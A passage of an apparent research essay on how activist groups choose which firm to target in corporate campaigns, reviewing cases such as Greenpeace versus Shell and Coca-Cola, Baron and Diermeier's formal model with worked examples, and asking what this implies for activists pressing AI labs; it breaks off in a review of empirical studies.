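# Choosing Targets in Corporate Campaigns: The Most Responsive Firm or the Market Leader, and What This Implies for AI Labs

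## How a corporate campaign works and why the choice of target matters

People who want an industry to change its practices can ask a government for a law, or they can press the firms directly, which political economists call private politics. *Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) gives the example of Greenpeace and Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola sponsored the 2000 Sydney Olympics, and its dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons, which Greenpeace blamed for global warming. Greenpeace called a boycott instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw the gases. It also published a poster for supporters to paste on the machines, showing the polar bears from Coke's advertising sitting on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola then announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens games.

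Activists turned to firms in large part because legislatures had stopped acting. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, dates the shift to the years after the 1970s wave of American social regulation had begun to wane. Michael Brune, then head of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, explained, "We felt we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government." By 2013 the United States had gone 23 years without a major new environmental statute, according to a legal scholar cited by Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014) in *Private Politics and Public Interest*. On some problems, such as working conditions in a multinational's foreign suppliers, no single government has the authority to act. Roe (2025), in *The Political Limit to Shareholder-Driven Pro-Social Effort*, describes how analysts and activists similarly looked to investors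 for social reform because they thought government was broken.

This route covers fewer firms than legislation, because a statute binds every firm in its jurisdiction while a concession binds only the firm that made it, and often not legally. Rivals may take over the business that the conceding firm gives up (displacement), or change their own practices because of what happened to it (spillover). A campaign that wins its demand can therefore achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending largely on which firm the activists pressed.

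### The parts of a campaign

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, break a corporate campaign into a demand, a promised reward if the firm meets it, and a threat of harm if the firm refuses. The target is the firm that the campaign names and that could end the campaign by meeting the demand. Roughly, a firm gives in when it expects the campaign to hurt it more than the change would.

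Abito and colleagues observe that most campaigns offer no reward and rely on threatened harm alone. They note that the harm is usually to the firm's reputation, which makes it harder to recruit talented people or raise capital. Brayden King, a sociologist who studies such campaigns, told Kellogg Insight that this threat to reputation is the main source of activists' influence. The evidence on direct financial damage is weaker. Baron called the studies of boycotted firms' share prices largely inconclusive. Prices fell on the announcement in one sample of 40 boycotts, but market values rose in another sample of 54 target firms.

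Sometimes the damage to a company is easy to see. In April 1995 fourteen Greenpeace activists, joined by nine journalists, landed on the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure in the North Sea that Shell UK planned to sink in deep water. German television showed the soaked protesters for weeks, and in June sales at Shell's German petrol stations dropped by 20 to 30 percent. Shell UK gave up the plan that month. Its retreat was good evidence that it was under pressure, but poor evidence about the merits of the demand. Greenpeace later apologised for estimating that there were 5,000 tons of oily sludge on board, when Shell had put the figure at about 100, and two scientists wrote in *Nature* that sinking the structure would probably have done little harm.

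### Why activists name one firm

Campaigns use up money, staff and public attention, all of which activists have little of. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, give this as the reason that activists who want to change a whole industry still target one firm, or a few, at a time. Boycotts are another reason to limit the number of targets, because buyers need an alternative. Baron's advice on choosing a target stresses products that buyers can easily replace with a competitor's, and drivers who boycotted every brand of petrol would have no competitor to switch to.

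According to Animal Charity Evaluators, staff at The Humane League, an American animal protection group, first write privately to many retailers and restaurant chains. They mention competitors that have already adopted the policy and ask what the company plans to do. Often the company doesn't reply. The group then picks a much smaller number of these companies for public campaigns, and it can tell the public that it tried to talk first.

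Campaigns across whole economies are just as concentrated. *Local Global Watchdogs* (Koenig, Krautheim and colleagues, 2021) found that about 80 percent of the campaigns in a large international dataset targeted roughly 20 percent of the firms. The choice of target also matters to the other firms, because it is their best clue to who might be next. In Baron's 2016 model, activists threaten many more firms than they have the resources to fight, and firms must decide on their practices before they know whom the activists will pick. Many therefore self-regulate, meaning they voluntarily go beyond what the law requires, to head off a possible campaign.

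### Three rules for choosing

Activists can follow a responsive-first rule, starting with the firm most likely to concede. Such a firm takes less effort to beat, and its concession gives the activists a victory to show donors and a precedent to show other firms. David Coman-Hidy, then the head of The Humane League, described such a case in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League*. The group began its drive for better treatment of chickens raised for meat with a campaign against Aramark, a catering company, which agreed after five weeks. Compass Group, Aramark's largest competitor, made the same commitment within 30 minutes, and 40 more companies followed. Thirty minutes is too short for a company to work out a purchasing policy, so the spillover presumably began before Aramark conceded, with Compass preparing its answer as it watched the campaign.

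But Aramark was also very large, so its case equally supports a leader-first rule, which is to begin with the largest firm. Fortune (2015) reported that Aramark would buy 230 million eggs that year, about as many as 890,000 average Americans eat. One decision by a buyer of that size changes what its suppliers produce, and Walmart has more than 10,000 suppliers in China alone. Smaller firms may also take the leader's practice as the industry's norm. Josh Balk of the Humane Society of the United States told Fortune that a corporation's worldwide policy also rules out "geographic displacement of cruelty", since the firm cannot continue the old practice in another country. That is true of the firm's own purchases, but a competitor can still buy what the firm no longer wants.

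A laggard-first rule targets the firm whose conduct is worst, because that firm does more damage per unit sold than its rivals, most deserves the blame, and easily provokes outrage. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and People & Planet followed this reasoning when they launched the StopEsso boycott in Britain in May 2001. They held every oil company responsible for global warming but singled out Esso, Exxon Mobil's European brand, because it refused to accept that burning oil was the cause. BP and Shell had left the lobby that disputed the science, and motorists could buy from them instead.

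Scholars of activism disagree about which kind of firm activists prefer to target. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) describes both views. Some researchers expect activists to choose firms that have given way before, because these take less effort. Others expect them to choose the most stubborn firms, because stubbornness provokes the anger that brings supporters out. The two accounts concern different resources, so a movement short of money has reason to choose a firm likely to give way, while one short of supporters may need a firm that will make people angry.

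Suppose three firms sell all of a country's potting compost, and activists want them to stop using peat because digging it up destroys bogs.

| Firm | Share of sales | Peat in each bag | Chance of conceding if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Quill | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Tarn | 15% | 80% | 10% |

The activists begin with Quill under responsive-first, Marlow under leader-first and Tarn under laggard-first. Tarn is the worst behaved, but Marlow uses more peat. Out of every 100 bags sold, Marlow's contain 30 bags' worth of peat, Tarn's 12 and Quill's 7.5.

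Suppose the activists can afford one campaign. Multiplying each firm's peat by its chance of conceding gives an expected saving of 9 bags' worth from Marlow, 5.25 from Quill and 1.2 from Tarn, so they should press Marlow, reluctant as it is. Now give them money for two campaigns, against Quill and Marlow. If neither result affects the other, the expected saving is 14.25 whichever firm comes first. But if a win at Quill would raise Marlow's chance of conceding from 30 to 50 percent, starting with Quill lifts the total to 18.45. The case for beginning with the most responsive firm, when that firm is small, depends almost entirely on spillover. (These sums also assume that gardeners do not simply switch to a brand that still contains peat.)

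The three rules can also agree. Suppose Marlow and Tarn trade recipes, so that Marlow's bags hold the most peat, and suppose Marlow also has a famous brand and customers ready to leave it, so that its chance of conceding is 80 percent. Marlow is then the target under all three rules. An outsider watching the campaign could not tell which rule the activists had followed, and the same is true of many well-known campaigns.

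The same rule need not suit every industry. In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019) modelled an activist choosing between two rival firms. When the firms sell distinct products and compete only loosely, the activist tends to target the one already inclined to do more, such as the market leader. When they sell a commodity and compete closely, the activist targets the one inclined to do less.

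### Traits that are easily confused

A firm's size, visibility, reputation, conduct and responsiveness can vary independently, but discussions of targets often conflate them.

A firm's size is measured by its sales, purchases or output, and its visibility by how much attention the press and public pay to it. A maker of machine tools can be huge but unknown to anyone who doesn't buy machine tools. Reputation is what people think of a firm, which can differ from how it behaves. In the late 1990s BP won praise from environmentalists for setting a target to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, while it remained the largest oil producer on Alaska's North Slope. When BP sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, Greenpeace used BP's green image against it. In November 2002 BP left the group lobbying to open the refuge.

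A good reputation can attract a campaign. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used boycott data to test whether a responsible image protects firms, and found that it made them more likely to be targeted. They suggest that misconduct stands out more against a good image, and that targeting a reputable firm brings the cause more publicity. Deborah James of Global Exchange, a human rights group that pressed Starbucks over fair trade coffee, said the company's claims of social responsibility opened "the door for us to target them".

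A firm with a good record, however, can defend itself. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it gave black-owned firms and banks a larger share of its business. Minorities made up 18 percent of the company's employees, and it had $10 million on deposit in minority banks and good relations with black leaders in St. Louis, its home city. A black vice president of the company followed Jackson from city to city and held his own press conferences. Jackson never got the agreement he wanted, and in 1983 he attributed the dispute to a "failure of communication".

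Activists may also be inclined to spare the better firm. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) ran an online experiment in which participants played activists facing two invented internet companies, one with a basic privacy policy and one with none. Participants playing the confrontational activist threatened a milder campaign against the company that had a policy. They did not have to win over journalists, though, and outside the laboratory publicity is a large part of what makes a reputable firm worth attacking.

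Responsiveness, finally, is how likely a firm is to concede when pressed, and outsiders can judge it only from how the firm has responded before. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, measured it at 300 large American firms between 1993 and 2009 by whether each firm fought to keep shareholders' proposals on social issues off the ballot, let them go to a vote or agreed to them. Firms that activists often attacked were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or to publish reports on it, and these firms later became more receptive. Nike resisted its critics for years and then became one of the most receptive companies in its industry. A laggard can therefore become responsive if somebody first makes the effort to press it while it refuses.

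A reputable firm may also refuse to concede because it fears inviting further campaigns. Managers at Starbucks worried in 2000 that giving in to Global Exchange would mark the company as an easy target. Amer and Bonardi found a similar caution among the 350 largest companies on the London stock market. After activists attacked a firm over the environment, only peers in the middle of the industry's range improved their environmental scores. The worst performers had too little credibility to gain from a first step, and Amer and Bonardi argue that the best would only have drawn more attention to themselves.

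### Reaching a firm through its customers

Activists cannot put direct pressure on some firms, because these firms sell to other businesses, own no brand that a shopper would recognise, and may operate in a country where the activists have no supporters. To influence such a firm, activists press one of its customers. Greenpeace's American branch campaigned against Nestlé, the Swiss food company, over palm oil from Sinar Mas, an independent supplier in Indonesia. Nestlé had no legal control over Sinar Mas, but it had well-known products and could buy its palm oil elsewhere.

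The same method can work on suppliers with many customers. Staples, an American chain of office supply shops, stopped buying from Asia Pulp and Paper, which critics accused of clearing Indonesian forests, and resumed only after the paper company had agreed to a forest preservation pledge. In such campaigns activists target the buyer, even though another firm does the damage. According to Abito and colleagues, they do so because the consumer-facing company has more to lose from bad publicity than the firms behind it. Activists can also press a firm's suppliers to withhold something it needs. Either way, the pressure is only as strong as the business relationship, and a supplier that finds customers who care less about its conduct can carry on as before.

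### The question for AI

Activists who want artificial intelligence developers to slow down or take more care face the same choice. The main frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Observers usually call Anthropic, and to a lesser degree Google DeepMind, safety-focused. That label describes reputation and perhaps conduct, but not how readily either company would concede to outsiders or how far its rivals would follow. Hunger strikers in 2025 nonetheless chose to sit outside the offices of these two companies. Do the reasons for starting with the firm most likely to concede justify pressing safety-focused labs before less careful ones?

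## A model of demands, threats and the choice of target

Baron and Diermeier built a small mathematical model of the demand, the reward and the threat. In it, the activist prefers the firm most likely to concede, other things being equal. The algebra shows how much those other things must differ before a firm less likely to concede becomes the better target.

Alder and Birch, two invented dry cleaners in the same town, illustrate the symbols. Both use a toxic solvent, and a local group wants them to use less of it.

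### The firm's decision

Let x be the amount of solvent that a cleaner has given up. It starts at x_0, and the activists demand that it go to x_D. The firm's profit is π(x), which falls as x rises because the change costs money. If the firm agrees, the activists give it a reward worth r, such as the customers that an endorsement brings in. If it refuses, they do it harm worth h, such as the customers that a boycott drives away. The firm cannot haggle, so it concedes if

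π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

The left side is what the firm earns by agreeing, and the right side is what it earns by refusing. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that pressures AI companies, uses a practitioner's version of the same comparison.

Some managers will refuse a demand regardless of what the firm stands to gain or lose. Baron and Diermeier therefore assume that a firm is responsive with probability p, in which case it follows the rule above, and recalcitrant with probability 1 − p, in which case it always refuses. The activists know p but not which kind of firm they face. In this basic version, a bigger threat allows the activists to demand more from a responsive firm but does not make a recalcitrant one any more likely to give in.

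On the activists' side, v(x) is the value they place on the firm's conduct, c(r) is what a reward costs them and g(h) is what it costs them to inflict harm. They pay for the reward only if the firm concedes, and for the harm only if it refuses. Their expected utility is

u = p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x_0) − g(h)]

Without a campaign, the activists would get v(x_0). The gain from campaigning, G, is their payoff with the campaign minus v(x_0). If G is negative for the best campaign they can design, they don't campaign.

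### The best campaign

The activists have no reason to leave a conceding firm better off than a refusing one, so they raise the demand until the two sides of the firm's condition are equal. To get exact answers, Baron and Diermeier work an example with simple functions:

- v(x) = γx, where γ is the value to the activists of one unit of change
- π(x) = Π − ηx, where Π is a constant and η is what one unit of change costs the firm
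- c(r) = αr², where a high α means that rewards are expensive to provide
- g(h) = βh², where a high β means that harm is expensive to inflict

The squares mean that each further dollar of reward or harm costs the activists more than the last. The firm's condition becomes η(x_D − x_0) = r + h, so a dollar of either reward or threat buys 1/η units of change, worth γ/η to the activists. Substituting this into their expected utility gives

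G = p[γ(r + h)/η − αr²] − (1 − p)βh²

The activists increase the reward until one more dollar would add as much to their expected costs as to their expected benefits, which happens when pγ/η = 2pαr. For the threat, the equivalent point is pγ/η = 2(1 − p)βh. Solving these gives the best campaign:

r = γ / (2ηα)

h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

x_D = x_0 + (r + h)/η

The reward does not depend on p, because the activists give it only when they also get what they wanted. The threat rises steeply with p, because activists benefit from a threat when the firm gives in and spend resources on it when the firm refuses. A large threat against a firm that will almost certainly give in therefore takes few resources on average.

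In this example, γ, η, α and β all equal 1, money is measured in thousands of dollars, and solvent is measured in hundreds of litres. Alder is responsive with probability 0.8 and Birch with probability 0.2.

| | Alder (p = 0.8) | Birch (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm | 2 | 0.125 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demand beyond current practice | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Expected gain to the activists | 1.0 | 0.0625 |

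The group asks Alder to give up 250 litres, offers it goodwill worth $500 and threatens it with a loss of $2,000. Four times in five, the group wins 2.5 units at a cost of 0.25, which adds 1.8 to its expected gain. One time in five, it spends 4 on a boycott that changes nothing, which subtracts 0.8. Its expected gain is therefore 1.0, sixteen times its expected gain from Birch.

The threat is also four times as large as the reward at Alder, but only a quarter as large at Birch. This is part of Baron and Diermeier's explanation of why campaigns are usually negative. Activists select responsive firms, and threatening those firms takes fewer resources than rewarding them. They add that rewards make an industry more profitable and so attract investment into the activity that the activists oppose, whereas harm discourages it. Anything that makes harm easier to inflict, as the internet may have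 done, should lead to larger demands and an even heavier reliance on threats.

### How much responsiveness is worth

When α and β both equal 1, the gain simplifies to

G = γ²p / (4η²(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is 4 for Alder and 1/4 for Birch, which accounts for the sixteenfold gap. But γ is squared, because a higher γ makes each unit of change worth more and also justifies a bigger campaign. Birch is therefore as good a target as Alder if a unit of change there is worth four times as much. The activists would then demand 2.5 units from either firm, although at Birch they would rely on a reward of 2 and a threat of only 0.5.

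That fourfold figure assumes the group can offer rewards. If it can only make threats, its gain is proportional to p²/(1 − p), and Alder is worth 64 times as much as Birch. Each unit of change at Birch would then have to be worth eight times as much as at Alder to make the firms equally good targets. If the group only offers rewards, its gain is proportional to p, and change at Birch need be worth only twice as much. The eightfold figure is more realistic because most real campaigns rely on threats. A group that can offer rewards has more reason to approach a stubborn firm than one that can't. Baron and Diermeier find that all three kinds of group can coexist, since in their example each gains the same amount per dollar it expects to spend.

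The formula probably overstates the gain from targeting responsive firms, because it assumes a group can carry out a threat of any size. The best threat grows without limit as p approaches 1, and at p = 0.99 it is 49.5, far beyond what a small group could carry out. If the group could never inflict more than 0.5, its gain at Alder would fall from 1.0 to 0.55, and Birch would be as good a target once change there was worth just under three times as much as change at Alder.

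The other reason is credibility. After Alder has refused, a boycott costs the group 4 and gains it nothing, so the group is tempted to walk away. It has a motive to follow through only if it expects to run more campaigns and wants the next firm to believe its threats. If a group caught bluffing can never win anything again, it will carry out its threat against Alder only if it values a campaign next year at least 80 percent as much as one today. For the small threat against Birch, 20 percent is enough. Baron and Diermeier find more generally that, however patient the activists are, they will be tempted not to follow through if the firm is responsive enough. Firms that are very likely to concede therefore face milder campaigns than the formula for a single campaign implies.

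Size does not appear in the formula. A litre of solvent does the same damage whichever cleaner uses it, and a large firm matters only because it has more litres to give up, because its rivals copy it, or because the same effort hurts it more. For this last advantage to make up for Birch's stubbornness, with everything else equal, a given sum spent on a boycott would have to hurt Birch almost nine times as much as Alder. Advocates of a leader-first rule have a stronger argument in the leader's influence on other firms, which raises γ.

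In the example, even Birch is worth a small campaign, because the first few dollars of reward or harm cost the activists almost nothing. Real campaigns also have start-up costs, such as research and staff. With a start-up cost of 0.1, a group that values change at 1 per unit would leave Birch alone, while a more passionate group that values it at 2 would expect to gain 0.25 and go ahead. Baron reached a similar conclusion in his 2016 model, where radical activists target harder firms than moderates do, and some firms are too hard for either group to target and just maximise their profits.

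### Adding displacement and spillover

Baron and Diermeier's activists care about the conduct of the firm they target. If they care about the whole industry, the model must also account for what other firms do. The simplest way to do this, which goes beyond their paper, is to adjust γ. Let d be the share of the abandoned activity that rivals take over, and let s be the change at other firms for each unit of change at the target. A unit of change at the target is then worth γ(1 − d + s).

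Suppose that Alder gives up 100 litres of solvent, but some of its customers dislike the new method and move to other shops, which then use 75 litres more. Only a quarter of the improvement remains, so γ falls from 1 to 0.25. Because γ is squared, the gain falls to a sixteenth, or 0.0625, which is the same as Birch offers.

This comparison assumes that Birch loses none of its improvement to rivals. If both firms lost three quarters of their improvement, both campaigns would achieve less, but Alder would still be well ahead. The choice changes because of differences between the firms, and a combination of smaller effects can be enough. If Alder loses half of its improvement to rivals, while every litre Birch gives up leads another shop to give up a litre, the gain is 0.25 at either firm.

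Squaring also magnifies mistakes. An activist who expects rivals to take a quarter of the business, when they will take half, overestimates the gain more than twofold. Activists usually have to guess these figures because customers move only after the firm has changed.

Spillover can also raise the next firm's probability of conceding. Suppose a concession by Alder lifts Birch's p from 0.2 to 0.5. If change at Birch is worth 1 per unit, the expected gain there rises from 0.0625 to 0.25, which hardly matters. If it is worth 4 per unit, the gain rises from 1.0 to 4.0. Pressing Alder and then Birch then has an expected gain of 4.4, compared with 2.0 if Alder's concession had no effect on Birch. Even if rivals offset three quarters of Alder's improvement, the total would fall only to about 3.5. A responsive firm whose own change achieves very little can therefore be the right place to start,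 provided that its concession makes the more important firm more likely to concede. But if Birch picks up the customers who left Alder, it earns more from the old solvent and has a better reason to refuse.

### The advantage of looking tough

A firm that knows about these calculations will not want to look responsive. The activists demand as much as a firm will concede, so conceding leaves it exactly as badly off as the threatened harm would. Alder spends 2.5 on the change and receives a reward of 0.5, which leaves it 2 worse off, whereas Birch would be 0.125 worse off if it conceded. Lyon, Diermeier and Dowell (2014) write in *Editors' Introduction* that "more accommodating targets will face more aggressive campaigns".

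Baron and Diermeier extend the model to firms that can disguise themselves. Hard firms have a low probability of conceding, and soft firms have a high one. Before the activists choose a target, each firm acts either tough or accommodating. Hard firms always act tough, and soft firms may bluff by doing the same.

Suppose that half of all firms are hard, with p = 0.2, the other half are soft, with p = 0.8, and half of the soft firms bluff. Two thirds of the firms that look tough are then hard, and activists put the chance that such a firm will concede at 0.4. The best threat against it is about 0.33 and the best demand about 0.83. A soft firm that bluffs loses about $333, compared with $2,000 for one that is openly soft. Bluffing also hurts the hard firms, because activists who could recognise them would threaten them with only $125.

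Soft firms are more tempted to bluff when activists value the change more or when soft firms are more responsive. They are less tempted when change is costly to the firm or harm is costly to inflict, because the campaign would then be mild anyway. If every soft firm bluffed, activists would learn nothing from a tough manner and would treat all firms as having an even chance of conceding.

Always targeting the most responsive firm first works less well over time, because other firms learn to hide their responsiveness and activists have worse information when they choose their next target. The Starbucks managers who worried about looking like an easy target were reasoning this way. A movement can ignore this problem if it campaigns only once, but not if it plans to target an industry's firms one by one.

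*Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (van der Made, 2019) models a group that does not know what cleaner technology would cost the firm, and a firm that does not know how much the group cares. A group that cares a great deal signals this to the firm, which makes the firm more inclined to change. Sometimes the firm refuses even then, despite the group's threat to inform a large fraction of consumers. A firm's past refusals are therefore an imperfect guide to its responsiveness, since they may partly reflect its doubts about how much earlier campaigners cared, or the cost of what they asked for.

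Firms can also fight back. In another extension of Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign succeeds with probability

q = θh / (θh + f)

where θ is public support for the campaign and f is how hard the firm fights. If the threatened harm is 2, the firm fights with an intensity of 2 and θ is 1, the activists have an even chance. If public support doubles, their chance rises to two thirds. Activists therefore also look for a firm that would find it expensive to fight and an issue on which the public is behind them. Whether a responsive firm fights at all depends on what it expects to happen after it loses.

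### The hold-up problem

A firm can improve before a campaign starts and hope that the activists leave it alone. This can suit both sides. The group expects a gain of 1.0 from campaigning against Alder, so it would do equally well if Alder gave up 1.0 voluntarily. Alder stands to lose 2 in a campaign, so any voluntary concession between 1 and 2 leaves it better off and the activists no worse off.

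But once Alder has given up 1.0, that becomes its new x_0. In the linear example, neither the best threat nor the size of the extra demand depends on where the firm starts, so the group's best move is to run the same campaign again and demand a further 2.5. Alder would then lose 3 in total, instead of the 2 it would have lost by waiting. If it foresees this, it will not concede early. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side declines to make a worthwhile investment because the other could exploit it afterwards.

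The same arithmetic explains why a firm with good practices can face the highest standard in its industry. The activists set their demand by adding to what the firm already does. If two firms are equally responsive, the activists ask both for the same additional step, so the firm that already does more must meet a higher standard than its rival.

Activists can solve this problem by committing to stop once the firm agrees, and a group that expects to negotiate with many firms has a motive to keep its word. But companies' promises to activists often have no legal force, and Abito and colleagues point out that activists can enforce such a promise by credibly threatening to restart the campaign. The group must therefore convince the firm that it will return if, and only if, the firm breaks the agreement.

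An agreement with one group, even a trustworthy one, does not bind the others. Staples worked with Greenpeace to monitor its Indonesian supplier's forest pledge, but the Rainforest Action Network went on criticising Staples and protesting at its shops. A truce also may not last. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an American animal rights group, worked with McDonald's for nine years on its animal welfare policies. It ended the truce in 2009 in a dispute over how to slaughter chickens, because it thought McDonald's had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes the "McCruelty" campaign that followed. PETA may have had good reasons, but other companies deciding whether to cooperate could see that nine years of talks had not protected McDonald's.

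In Baron and Diermeier's model of contested campaigns, this uncertainty determines whether firms resist. The target fights if the activists cannot promise to leave it alone once it is defeated. If they can make that promise, a responsive firm concedes at once and only a recalcitrant one fights. A group that restrains itself after a victory can therefore make its next campaign easier to win.

Baron assumes in his 2016 model that activists cannot make this promise. To prevent a campaign, a firm must improve so much that an activist would see too little to gain from targeting it. A soft firm must improve more, since the activist expects to gain more from a campaign against it. Some soft firms decide that this is too much and risk a campaign, improving only enough to make it less likely to succeed. Activists may thus appear to single out soft firms partly because firms that could prevent a campaign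 with smaller improvements have already done so.

### A race to improve

When activists have several possible targets, a firm can escape a campaign by looking like a less attractive target than its rivals, even if the activists have promised nothing. Baron and Diermeier compare the result to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Here the firms bid by making improvements, and the winner escapes the campaign.

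Suppose Alder has an identical twin, and the group announces that it will press whichever of the two offers to do less. Either firm would lose 2 from a campaign, so each will offer up to 2 to avoid one, and the bidding goes that high. The winner gives up 2 units of solvent. The group then presses the loser, which gives up another 2 units on average. The total is 4 units, compared with 2 from a campaign against a single firm.

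If Birch replaces the twin, Alder has to offer much less. Birch would lose only 0.125 from a campaign, so it will not bid more than that, and Alder can avoid the campaign by offering slightly more. This works as in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A firm that fears a campaign will therefore not improve much if its rivals are indifferent to one, and activists who want a race to improve need at least two firms with something to lose.

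Activists also need to reward improvement when they choose a target. A group that simply targets the firm with the highest p gives firms no credit for what they have already done. Alder could halve its use of solvent and still be first on the list. The race depends on activists targeting a firm because it has done less than its rivals, which is part of the reasoning behind a laggard-first rule. Firms would rather not race, and Baron and Diermeier note that they have an incentive to act together. For example, when supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, pressed the American timber industry, its trade association helped set up a certification scheme of its own.

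The formal model in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* adds a second activist group that prefers to work with firms. This cooperative group can partner with only one of two firms, and the confrontational group attacks the other. The firms compete for the partnership by offering improvements. If neither group has a favourite and both firms face the same threat, each firm offers r + h, where r is the value of the partnership and h is the harm the firm avoids. The cooperative group therefore gets more from its partner when the confrontational group threatens more harm, which gives it a reason to help pay for the threats.

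Favouritism weakens the bidding. In an example from Baron, Neale and Rao, the cooperative activist's preference for the firm with better practices is worth 3 units. That firm offers 2 units less than its rival and still wins the partnership 60 percent of the time. In their experiment, participants playing the company with a privacy policy likewise expected the cooperative activist to favour them, and they offered less. A firm that knows activists will spare it because of its good record therefore has less reason to do more.

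### When the possible targets are competitors

So far the firms have affected one another mainly through the activists. Competitors also take each other's customers, and several models cover how this influences the choice of target.

Abito and colleagues base their model on reputation. A better reputation raises a firm's profit, but each improvement adds less than the one before. Suppose that rising from a poor reputation to a fair one is worth $6 million a year, and rising from fair to good is worth $2 million. A firm with a fair reputation has $2 million to gain by improving its conduct. If activists lower its reputation to poor, it has $6 million to gain, so it works harder. The risk of such a fall also makes it more careful beforehand. If each improvement instead added more than the one before, activists would do better to help the firm build its reputation, because a firm with a better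 reputation would then try harder.

*Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) models an activist that tends to keep a firm in the range of reputations where it is strongly motivated to improve. Patient firms, and firms whose brand depends heavily on good citizenship, are the most likely to face an activist that relies on confrontation. Such a firm cannot expect good conduct to earn praise automatically, because a firm that feels secure in its reputation has less reason to keep improving.

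In their 2019 chapter, Abito and colleagues model an activist choosing between two firms. If the firms are in different industries, the activist tends to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to reputation, because these firms have the most to gain from repairing any damage. If the firms are in the same industry, the activist switches from the firm inclined to do more to its rival as competition increases. The firm inclined to do more may simply be the more patient one.

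Displacement is a plausible reason for the switch. Where products differ, customers mostly stay with their firm, so the activist can target whichever firm will respond most. In a commodity market, customers move easily between firms, so damaging the better firm's reputation sends business to the worse one, and vice versa.

Customers' movements are also central to *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (Innes 2004). Two firms of unequal size each choose between a cheap, dirty production method and a cleaner, more expensive one. An environmental group can spend money on a boycott, which makes customers less willing to buy from the boycotted firm. The firms first decide whether to commit to clean production. The group then picks a target and a budget, the firms make their final choice of method, and the group can call off the boycott if its target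 gives in. Innes assumes that the firms and the group know each other's positions, so nobody bluffs.

Depending on the costs, both firms may give in to the threat, or neither may. At intermediate costs, two kinds of boycott can occur. The group may launch a large boycott against the large firm, which quickly concedes. Or the large firm, expecting this, commits in advance to changing, and the group runs a small, lasting boycott against the small firm. The group has little to gain from so small a target and spends little on the boycott, so enduring it costs the small firm less than changing. The group persists because each customer it drives away now buys from a clean producer. Innes assumes that shoppers always buy the product from one firm or the other, and he notes that his prediction that lasting boycotts spare the dominant firm is sensitive to this assumption.

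The Independent's *Protesters advised on best boycotts* reported Innes's practical advice from this work, which was that campaigners should begin with the large company. If it gives in, they have won the bigger prize, and if it refuses, its smaller rivals will give in to take its trade. Boycotting a small company, on this advice, is a waste of money, because it will refuse and encourage larger firms to do the same. This leader-first rule depends on shoppers having a rival to move to and caring enough to move. Their switching helps the activists while the target is refusing, but it can hurt the activists after the target concedes, if the new practice raises prices and shoppers leave for a firm that has not changed.

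The firms in Innes's model differ in size but have the same motives. Baron's 2009 model has one morally managed firm and one self-interested firm. Lyon and colleagues explain that the moral firm first meets what it regards as its duty and then maximises profit, while the self-interested firm behaves well only when doing so is profitable. Good conduct can be profitable because some customers prefer to buy from a responsible company and some investors like to own shares in one. Citizens also donate to an activist group, which chooses one of the firms to pressure.

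The group's choice of firm depends on how capable the group is and on whether citizens distinguish voluntary good conduct from concessions made under pressure. If citizens give equal credit for both, the group is more likely to target the moral firm, which gives in more easily. Highly capable groups attract more donations, target the self-interested firm and obtain more change, while less capable groups target the moral firm. A weak group would therefore start with the most responsive firm, and would have reason to move on to more resistant firms as it grew stronger.

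In *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012), Baron reached a different result by allowing activists to specialise, with one confronting firms and another working with them. If the firms would reject the confrontational activist's demand, the cooperative activist partners with the socially responsible firm, and the confrontational one campaigns against the profit-maximising firm. If the threat is strong enough to make the firms accept, no campaign takes place, and the cooperative activist has no preference between them. The campaigns that outsiders see therefore target the profit-maximising firm, even if the responsible firm would have been easier to beat, because the responsible firm is already working with the cooperative activist.

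These models cannot all describe the same industry, and the evidence on real firms does not clearly favor one of them. Baron, Harjoto and Jo (2011) found in *The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance* that social pressure rose with a firm's social performance, as it would if activists preferred soft targets. McDonnell and colleagues, however, argue that the most receptive and the most resistant firms both attract more campaigns than those in between.

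## Which firms environmental campaigns and boycotts picked, and which gave way

Researchers have collected records of real campaigns, mostly from newspapers, and compared the firms that activists targeted with those they left alone. Most of these studies find that confrontational activists choose large, well-known firms, often ones with a good reputation. Fewer studies show which firms then gave way, and their results are harder to interpret because activists choose their targets.

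### Size and visibility

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first statistical studies of how activists choose target firms. Lenox and Eesley built a simple model of a campaign and tested its predictions on US environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. According to Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, the data covered 552 campaigns against 273 firms, and smaller, less visible firms were less likely to be targets.

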